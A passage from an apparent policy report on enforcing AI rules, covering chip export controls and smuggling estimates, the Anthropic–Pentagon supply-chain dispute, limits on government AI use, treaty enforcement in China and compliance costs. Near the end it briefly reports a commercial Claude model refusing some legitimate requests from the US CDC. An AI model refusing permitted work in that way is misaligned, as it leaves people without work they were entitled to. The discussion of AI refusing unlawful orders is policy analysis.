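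The companies in the known cases also had fairly little to gain from breaking the rules. OpenAI stood to gain an earlier release of a coding model, or a faster test, and xAI put off its own paperwork for a few months. No company in these cases was choosing between obeying a rule and gaining a decisive advantage. These cases are some evidence of how companies treat rules when G is modest and q is close to zero, but very little evidence of what they would do if they could gain power that nobody could take away.

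### Costs that companies accepted

Companies have sometimes delayed their plans or spent money for the sake of safety when no law required it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. It had also slowed work on its Astra model because of the risk of cyberattacks. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic pays for filters against biological weapons, though no rule requires it to.

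Self-interest can explain most of this. OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face after Hugging Face had gone to the FBI, so it would have had trouble keeping the attack quiet. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider pointed out that OpenAI gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. But whatever the motive, a two-week pause is a real sacrifice when rivals are only months behind. It counts against the strong form of the objection, that companies near the frontier always take the immediate gain.

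OpenAI's pause does less to ease the fear that rules put careful companies at a disadvantage. A Google DeepMind employee who had signed an open letter asking the American government for a way to slow the race told Dixit that the pause hadn't changed their view that the government needed to intervene. The employee said that only the leaders are in a position to slow down, and asked whether anyone thought xAI would ever do so voluntarily.

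## Have export controls on AI chips held?

US export controls on AI chips are the largest real test so far of a binding AI rule that many people profit from breaking. AI companies have so far had fairly little to gain by breaking the rules on frontier models. Chip dealers can gain much more, because the United States restricts sales of its best chips to China, and Chinese buyers will pay up to twice the normal price for them. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers had probably taken the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute.

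### What the rules forbid

Exporters need a licence to send AI chips above a certain performance level to China or to a Chinese company's operations abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes the rules, grants the licences and investigates breaches, which the Department of Justice prosecutes. The blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the bureau's budget for chip controls at about $50 million a year, which is 2% of the value of the servers in the largest smuggling case.

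The rules have changed direction several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the limits and widens their scope |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system; the Trump administration announces in May that it won't enforce it |
| April 2025 | The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier limits, now needs a licence |
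| July 2025 | The US lifts the H20 restriction, and China then restricts imports of the chip itself |
| Early 2026 | BIS allows licensed sales of the much stronger H200, up to a cap |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to chips and requires licences for five more countries |

The last change closed a large gap. Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could generally rent time on the same chip in a Malaysian data centre without anyone breaking the law. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will supply significant compute to Chinese companies. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

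The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, so the rule covers fairly small customers as well as frontier developers. The firm also says some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable.

The five additional countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

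### How many chips got through?

Researchers have to extrapolate the scale of chip smuggling from the cases that come to light. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, those chips would have provided 10% of the training compute China acquired that year. Later researchers built on this estimate.

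Epoch AI's newer estimate of the total uses two methods. The first counts chips that left the legal supply chain. Allegations in indictments and news reports up to the end of 2025 add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this figure to account for false or exaggerated reports and chips that never reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The resulting median estimate is 530,000.

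The other calculation starts from the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. After allowing for buyers who bypass the dealers, it gets a median of 700,000. Combining the two calculations produces the estimate of 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

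The two medians are close, but both depend on guesses. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, and the same evidence implies eight times as much smuggling at 10% as at 80%.

Two cases, one involving the American server maker Super Micro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, also account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. Epoch AI counted them separately, but in December 2026 prosecutors alleged that the Super Micro defendants had diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, so Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice.

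China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production, and smuggled chips would bring its total to almost 1.9 million. Chinese buyers paid nearly $18 billion for H20s, the main legal import, which made up about 220,000 of the 1.2 million. If the highest estimate is right, smugglers supplied most of China's AI compute.

Smuggling appears to have tripled between 2024 and 2025, from about 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, partly because the H20 ban sent more buyers to the black market. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold over $1 billion of banned chips between April and July 2025, including the B200, one of Nvidia's best chips at the time (recounted in Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*).

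### The prosecutions

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) reported in November that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office. Most of the allegations remain unproven. The main cases differ enormously in size:

| Case | Alleged quantity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers | Four people charged, one of whom has pleaded guilty |
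| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal |
| Florida front company | 400 A100s shipped, plus two shipments that investigators stopped | Prosecutors asked the court to confiscate 50 H200s |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | An order for 750 servers worth about $170 million | Charged in March 2026 |

In March 2026, prosecutors charged Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, contractor Ting-Wei Sun and Ruei-Tsang Chang with conspiring to divert servers to China. Liaw and Sun were arrested, while Chang was a fugitive (Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Sun pleaded guilty in October, but Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). A superseding indictment added a fourth defendant, Shuwei Shao, on 8 December (Department of Justice, 2026, *Three Defendants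 Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*).

The defendants allegedly used false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits, according to *AI Chip Smuggling*, a briefing by the British research institute BISI. If so, any AI agreement that relies on counting chips could be vulnerable, because inspectors may mistake fakes for real chips.

In the smaller Florida case, investigators stopped some of the chips before they left. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors accused two men of using a fake property company to ship 400 A100s, an older chip, through Thailand and Malaysia. Law enforcement disrupted two further attempts, involving ten supercomputers and the 50 H200s. In the other cases, the chips were mostly gone by the time anyone was charged.

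### Does smuggling pay?

The Super Micro indictment alleges that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025 alone. Epoch AI reports that black-market prices can be 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. Middlemen who resold $510 million of servers at 1.5 times the manufacturer's price would gain $255 million before expenses.

The Export Control Reform Act, the main American law on these exports, allows a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial beside that gain. But the government can also impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, or $1.02 billion in this example. If smugglers had a 25% chance of paying it, the expected penalty would be

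0.25 × $1.02 billion = $255 million

This exactly cancels the gain. If the servers sold for twice the original price, the gain would be $510 million and deterrence would require a 50% chance of a penalty. The required chance doesn't depend on the size of the shipment, because the gain and the maximum penalty both rise in proportion to its value.

A 25% chance of paying a fine is probably too high an estimate, because Epoch AI's 25% is the share of smuggling that is discovered, and many discovered smugglers will never pay. A front company is unlikely to have a billion dollars, and a fugitive may be impossible to fine. On the other hand, the middlemen must split the gain among several people and cover their costs.

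Prison is a stronger deterrent for anyone American authorities can arrest, since the law allows up to 20 years for each criminal violation. It does little to deter dealers in China, where selling these chips is legal. For these dealers, q, the chance of being beyond punishment, is high even without a decisive advantage, because American authorities can't arrest them there.

### Who had reasons to look away?

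A chipmaker earns the same revenue whether its customer keeps the chips or resells them. Caro observes that Nvidia grew rich without knowing where its chips went (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion and dismissed some reports as "tall tales", according to CyberScoop. On 3 December 2026, Huang told a Senate committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

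The Megaspeed case shows how large a discrepancy a seller could have noticed. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had recorded only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. This doesn't prove that the other 50,000 went to China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, the month after Commerce investigators asked for its sales records.

In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive says he believes the company never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. That may be true, but a company can meet this standard by not asking questions. In November, 15 security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had "deliberately blinded itself" (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026). The new rule on remote access also depends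 on what the exporter knows, but it requires companies to investigate their customers' ownership.

Governments have also had reasons not to enforce the controls strictly. Countries such as Malaysia and Singapore benefit from data-centre investment and trade, while smuggling mainly harms the United States. The US government wants to hold China back, but it also wants Nvidia to thrive. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) reports that after Nvidia's lawyer called Jeffrey Kessler, a senior official, Commerce Department investigators had to clear any contact with Nvidia through Kessler. The department hasn't said who gave the order. In a joint statement, the Commerce and Justice Departments defended the Megaspeed investigation and said that some public reporting was inaccurate.

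### Can leaking controls still work?

Smugglers may supply a third of China's AI compute, including some of Nvidia's best chips. The controls may also have helped Chinese chipmakers. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI servers fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, while Chinese companies' share reached 41%.

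But the black-market price is good evidence that the controls have some effect. If chips flowed freely, nobody would pay double for them. A developer with a fixed budget who pays 1.5 times the normal price gets a third fewer chips, and one who pays twice the price gets half as many.

Chinese manufacturers also can't yet replace the chips that the controls keep out. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also reports that executives at leading Chinese developers name the shortage of compute as a main constraint. Anthropic competes with those developers and has lobbied for tighter controls, so its judgment that the controls have been "incredibly successful" deserves some suspicion. Anthropic says American models are at least several months ahead, which is a modest lead for such a large advantage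 in chips. It attributes the lead's size to loopholes in the controls and to Chinese companies training their models on the outputs of American ones.

The most useful comparison comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, whose projections for 2026 appear in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*:

| Scenario | New American compute for each unit of new Chinese compute |
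|---|---|
| No smuggling | 31 |
| Smuggling continues at its usual rate | 10 |
| The US allows sales of a leading chip | About 2 |

On these figures, smuggling closes much of the gap between the United States and China but leaves the United States far ahead. Legal sales would close most of the remaining gap, helping China catch up more than all the smuggling does.

The government has since partly relaxed the controls by licensing sales of the H200. The Center for a New American Security estimated that the cap would allow about 900,000 of these chips. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so that is more than the median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025. The licences may not have led to sales, though. Mills reports that Nvidia left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast for the first quarter of its 2027 financial year. The Commerce Department also approved H200 sales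 to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office seemed to be empty and whose owners had links to a fund on the department's own trade blacklist.

Looser rules could make the controls look more successful, because buyers who can get chips legally need smugglers less. Black-market demand seemed to fall after the US lifted the H20 restriction. Downs and colleagues found the same problem with treaties, where high compliance may mean only that the rule requires little.

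So the controls have worked moderately well at slowing a rival down, which they can do even if many chips get through. A ban on large training runs would work only if far fewer got through. The smuggled chips amount to about as much compute as xAI had at the end of 2025. If one organisation had them all and could run them together, it could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations, the highest of the treaty thresholds discussed earlier, in about three weeks. The chips are probably scattered among many buyers, but a government determined to break a treaty could try to gather them.

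### Could chips report where they are?

Location checks, which use the timed signals described earlier, could make smuggling much easier to notice. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away:

300,000 km per second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

If the server is in Singapore, a fast enough reply from the chip rules out mainland China. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away but can't make it seem nearer, unless they extract the secret key that identifies the chip and answer from somewhere else. A chip that is switched off or disconnected won't reply, which gives inspectors a reason to visit.

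Such checks might have revealed within days that Megaspeed's chips were missing. Nvidia already has its own system, Fleet Intelligence, which it says helps detect smuggling. Huang told the Senate that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia loses a customer whenever the system finds a smuggler, so a government would have good reason to want the results directly.

Location checks wouldn't do much to enforce the new rule on remote access. A check would correctly show that a chip was in Malaysia even if the chip was training a model for a company in Beijing. To find out who was using it, BIS would need the data centre's customer records and would have to trace who owned those customers, much as banks do when they look for money laundering.

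## Who restrains the government that enforces the rules?

Fines, licences and chip controls all need a government to enforce them, and that government may gain more from unrestricted AI than any company it supervises. It can use a powerful model to watch and police its citizens and to fight wars, whereas a company can use one to win customers. It also already has the legal authority and the armed forces to act on the results. Few people can punish a government for breaking a rule, and often it can write itself an exemption instead.

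### Where the rules stop

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies and intelligence agencies. A spy agency could therefore commission surveillance software from a company, and neither would have to follow the Act.

Police forces have less freedom. The Act lets them use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. But each member state decides to what extent regulators can fine its public bodies, so a government can exempt its own police.

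In the United States, the June 2026 executive order that ruled out mandatory licensing directed officials to write a framework under which companies could submit models up to 30 days before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in August the White House had no plans to publish the framework and would show it only to companies that might take part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

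The government can stop a release even without a licensing law. In June, it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which effectively took them off the market until the company strengthened their security. The controls may well have been justified, but if officials don't publish their criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a company that has angered the president gets the same treatment as one that hasn't.

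None of this limits what the government itself does with AI. The White House Accord sets controls for companies, and California's law excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

International limits are further off. Governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Even a binding treaty on weapons of war might not cover a government that used the same weapons against its own citizens.

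### The limits Anthropic wanted

Governments face few legal limits, and some of the practical limits on them have come from their suppliers. The clearest case is a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the history of the dispute.

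American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Amodei told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated.

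On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

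The penalty was severe. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone, while its contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the contract's maximum value.

The limits themselves were weak, because Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do or shut down a model it had already delivered. If the Pentagon had agreed to the limits and then secretly broken them, Anthropic would probably never have known.

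### Two courts, two answers

A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers. Hegseth relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Officials had worked with the company under the same limits for two years without calling it a risk. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential. The day after he signed the designation, a senior official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin found this conduct hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott Anthropic, but accepted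 that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the reasoning. The majority did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the law's definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic has no remote off switch, but it shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon can't use the same version forever. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

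Much of the ruling depends on the meaning of two verbs, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from the technology trade association CCIA. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Under these broad definitions, the law could apply to almost any supplier that restricts how the government uses its product. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, argued that "manipulate" must mean something deceptive and subversive because it appears in a list with "sabotage".

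The two rulings don't directly contradict each other, except on why the government acted:

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law covers | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person might manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
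| Result | Designation and boycott set aside | Designation stands |

Claude therefore remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. It has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

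### Should a company be able to refuse its government?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A serious argument lies behind the rhetoric. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, so a company that could decide which lawful operations an army carries out would hold the kind of unchecked power that AI rules should prevent.

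An army also has to know that its equipment will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said Anthropic would have made officers call it in real time for an exception to its limits. If so, that would have been unworkable in combat. Michael was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

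A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, Anthropic's limits would have ruled out little that the Pentagon wanted to do. The Pentagon may simply have objected to a supplier setting conditions, but its reaction gave outsiders a reason to wonder whether it did want those uses.

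Anthropic's best argument is that "all lawful uses" permits more than it seems to. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that agencies can legally buy data that Americans have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk. AI makes such data far more revealing, so the government could do much of what people would call mass surveillance without breaking the law. The executive also usually judges first whether its own conduct is lawful, and a court may not consider the question until much later, if at all.

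Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges that the Pentagon could decline to buy Claude if it didn't meet the Pentagon's needs (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). Henderson worried that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same supply-risk designation. Others shared this concern. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, retired military officers and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. It lists only one outside brief supporting the government, from Thayer.

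A company has a stronger case for refusing to sell than for controlling a product after the sale. If it refuses openly, the government can buy from another company and voters can judge both sides. A company that could secretly disable an army's systems would be dangerous even if its motives were good. Anthropic refused openly, and Lin found no evidence that it could interfere with a model once the Pentagon had it. The appeals ruling is worrying because it lets the government treat open refusal as a security threat.

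Still, the right to refuse is a weak check on a government that needs only one willing supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many others to choose from, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Suppose that five companies could do the job and each has a 70% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is only

0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

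With a single capable company, it would be 70%. A refusal therefore works best when one company is far ahead of the rest, which is also when that company is itself most dangerous.

### How a treaty could fail inside China

A Chinese developer would be very unlikely to win a lawsuit against the defence ministry. The Communist Party directs both the agencies that promote AI and those that supervise it, so no regulator could stop a project that the party leadership wanted. Enforcement tends to come in campaigns that follow the party's priorities. The state can restrain companies quickly, though. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's public share sale two days before trading was due to begin, after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them.

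This is a problem for treaty proposals that rely on independent national regulators. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI for a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, would give such regulators the power to end training runs and dissolve companies. In China, a treaty would do better to require competent regulators and let outsiders check their work. There is a partial precedent in China's civil nuclear industry, which the IAEA inspects alongside Chinese agencies that answer to the party. The precedent is limited because China, as a recognised nuclear power, chooses which sites to offer for inspection.

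Even if the leadership wanted to comply, local governments might not. Their officials benefit from growth and investment, so they might delay inspections or filter what they report to protect a successful local AI developer. During a national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. This changed when Beijing sent its own inspectors. The illegal CFC-11 emissions described earlier came mostly from around the same two provinces and fell once the central government stepped up inspections.

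Developers might cheat without any official's help. A Chinese or American company could train several models that each stay under a compute threshold and then merge them, or use smuggled chips that inspectors had not counted. In China, the party committees inside companies could help catch cheating, but an engineer who reported a breach to foreign inspectors might face prosecution for revealing state secrets.

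The gravest risk is that China's leadership decides to cheat. China still depends partly on foreign chips, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the countries that supply them, but that reason will weaken as Chinese chipmakers improve. If the leadership did break a treaty, the inspectors and party committees that had policed local cheating could help to hide the project, and only other states could respond. An American president could also order agencies to conceal a breach, though opposition politicians, journalists and courts would have a better chance of exposing it than they would in China. A treaty therefore needs the Chinese government's help to catch local cheating, as well as a separate way to check that the government is complying.

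### What if the executive ignores the check?

The hardest test for any domestic limit on government AI is whether it still works when the executive (the president or ministers and the agencies under them) decides to ignore it.

Courts passed an easier test in the Anthropic dispute. Lin temporarily blocked the boycott in March, and the government left it suspended while the case continued. But judges are reluctant to overrule the executive on national security. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the Pentagon's AI supply during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Its full ruling came almost seven months after the designation, which is slow if AI is improving quickly.

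Judges have no troops to enforce a ruling that a president defies. They depend on officials and soldiers to follow the ruling instead of the president, and AI could replace those people. Courts also can't act until someone brings a case. Anthropic could sue because Hegseth announced its punishment on social media, but people under secret surveillance don't know they have anything to sue over.

A legislature can refuse to fund a programme, investigate it or remove the leader responsible, but only if it knows what is happening. Section 3252 required Hegseth to tell congressional committees about the designation and the reasons for it. His letters didn't describe any milder measures he had considered, and Congress didn't ask for more. Withholding money might work against a large AI project, which needs chips and electricity for years. It would do little against a coup that was over in days,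 and even a slow project could continue if treasury officials paid for it illegally.

Legal limits on surveillance and force would at least make some abuses unlawful. Amodei wants to stop agencies from getting around privacy law by buying data, and to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by the police. Such laws would apply to a government whichever supplier it used. They would also narrow what "all lawful uses" covers. A president could still break them, but soldiers, engineers and companies would have stronger grounds for refusing to help.

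Divided control would make some abuses physically harder. Amodei suggests giving a court or legal review panel an off switch for autonomous weapons. Another version would require several people to approve a dangerous order before the system could act on it. Suppose three people must agree and each decides independently. If each has a 20% chance of approving an unlawful order, it goes through 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If the president has appointed three loyalists who each have an 80% chance of approving it, it goes through 51% of the time (0.8³).

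Requiring more approvals also causes delay and blocks some lawful orders. If each of the three approvers wrongly rejects 5% of lawful orders, about 14% of lawful orders will fail, a rate that would worry military commanders. Divided control also restrains only the systems it covers, so an executive that ignored the law could build a second system without the extra approvals, although that would take time and might be noticed.

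AI that refuses unlawful orders could restrain a government even when courts and legislatures are too slow. Amodei proposes training autonomous weapons to seek out and respond to legitimate oversight instead of obeying blindly. A refusal built into a model stays there until someone retrains or replaces it. But models can't always distinguish lawful orders from unlawful ones, and they sometimes refuse harmless requests. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. 80,000 Hours warns that competition between great powers could lead them to deploy military AI before such safeguards are ready.

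The D.C. Circuit's ruling may discourage companies from building these refusals. If motive doesn't matter, a company that trained a military model to refuse certain orders might look like a supply-chain risk, even if it only wanted to prevent a coup. A law requiring such training would remove that danger. But it wouldn't stop a president from having the military's models secretly retrained, unless someone outside the executive branch could inspect them.

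## Could the rules themselves concentrate power?

Rules meant to prevent concentration of power could also cause it. Compliance may cost more than small companies can afford, which would leave the market to larger ones. Companies may persuade legislators to write rules that suit them. An authority strong enough to stop the leading developers would be a new centre of power, with control over chips and research that everyone else needs.

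### Compliance costs

Many compliance costs are about the same for large and small companies. If every developer had to spend $20 million a year on safety evaluations, that would be 0.07% of revenue for a company that earns $30 billion, 4% for one that earns $500 million and 40% for one that earns $50 million. The smallest company might give up or sell itself to a rival.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan for slowing frontier development "regulatory capture". Sacks argued that large companies can absorb fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

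### What happened after Europe's data-protection law

Researchers have measured this effect in another industry. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, restricts how companies handle personal data. Most websites use outside vendors to supply advertisements, count visitors and host videos. A visitor's browser contacts these vendors directly, so researchers can see which ones a site uses.

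Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, checked more than 27,000 popular websites repeatedly during 2018, through a connection that appeared to come from France. One week after the GDPR took effect, the average site had cut its vendors by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites tended to keep their largest vendors. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google's.

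The researchers measured concentration by squaring each vendor's percentage market share and adding the results. Ten equal companies would score 1,000 (10 × 10²), and a monopoly would score 10,000. The score for all vendors rose 17%, from 146 to 171, which is like going from 68 equal companies to 58. In advertising it rose 25%.

By the end of 2018, overall concentration had returned to its earlier level, though advertising, which regulators had scrutinised most, was still 6.3% more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues trust their later figures less than their early ones, because they had no clean control group and sites had been adding vendors for years before the law. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so sites may have relaxed once they saw the law was not being enforced.

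Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, did have a control group. They followed 294 publishers from May 2017 to December 2019 and compared those subject to the law with those outside it. Both groups added trackers, but publishers subject to the law had about 15% fewer than they would have had without it. So the rebound that Johnson and colleagues saw may have been ordinary growth that hid a lasting effect. But the 15% is a difference in the number of trackers, so it doesn't show that the market stayed more concentrated.

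The review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites the 17% increase and concludes that small firms are increasingly disadvantaged. That conclusion goes too far, because the overall increase disappeared within about six months.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large vendors because those vendors offered better products or seemed less likely to cause legal trouble. AI rules could lead a hospital or bank to choose a large AI supplier for the same reasons.

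The comparison is weak in other respects. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) explains that the law favours companies that deal directly with consumers over advertising firms that don't, an advantage with no obvious equivalent in AI safety rules. Frontier developers also spend so much on chips that compliance is unlikely to be the main barrier to newcomers. The GDPR studies are good evidence that regulation can help the largest companies for a while, but they can't show how much it would help them in AI.

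### Whom do the current laws burden?

In an online exchange with the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei replied to the charge that regulation concentrates power. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. His example was California's SB 53, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He also argued that AI tends to concentrate power even without regulation, because more computing power produces more capable models.

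SB 53 mostly supports Amodei's first claim. It applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which excludes nearly all small custom models. Amodei exaggerated slightly when he said the law completely exempts companies below the revenue limit, because smaller developers of frontier models must still meet some of its reporting duties. However, neither its fines nor New York's apply to them.

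The EU's AI Act gives Sacks a better case. Its strictest duties depend on training compute, regardless of the developer's revenue. As the earlier table showed, 10,000 H100s could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 15 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $7 million, which many start-ups could afford. The maximum fine is also higher relative to turnover for small companies, because it never falls below €15 million, which is 30% of a €50 million turnover. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it would probably impose a much smaller one, but investors may still worry about the maximum.

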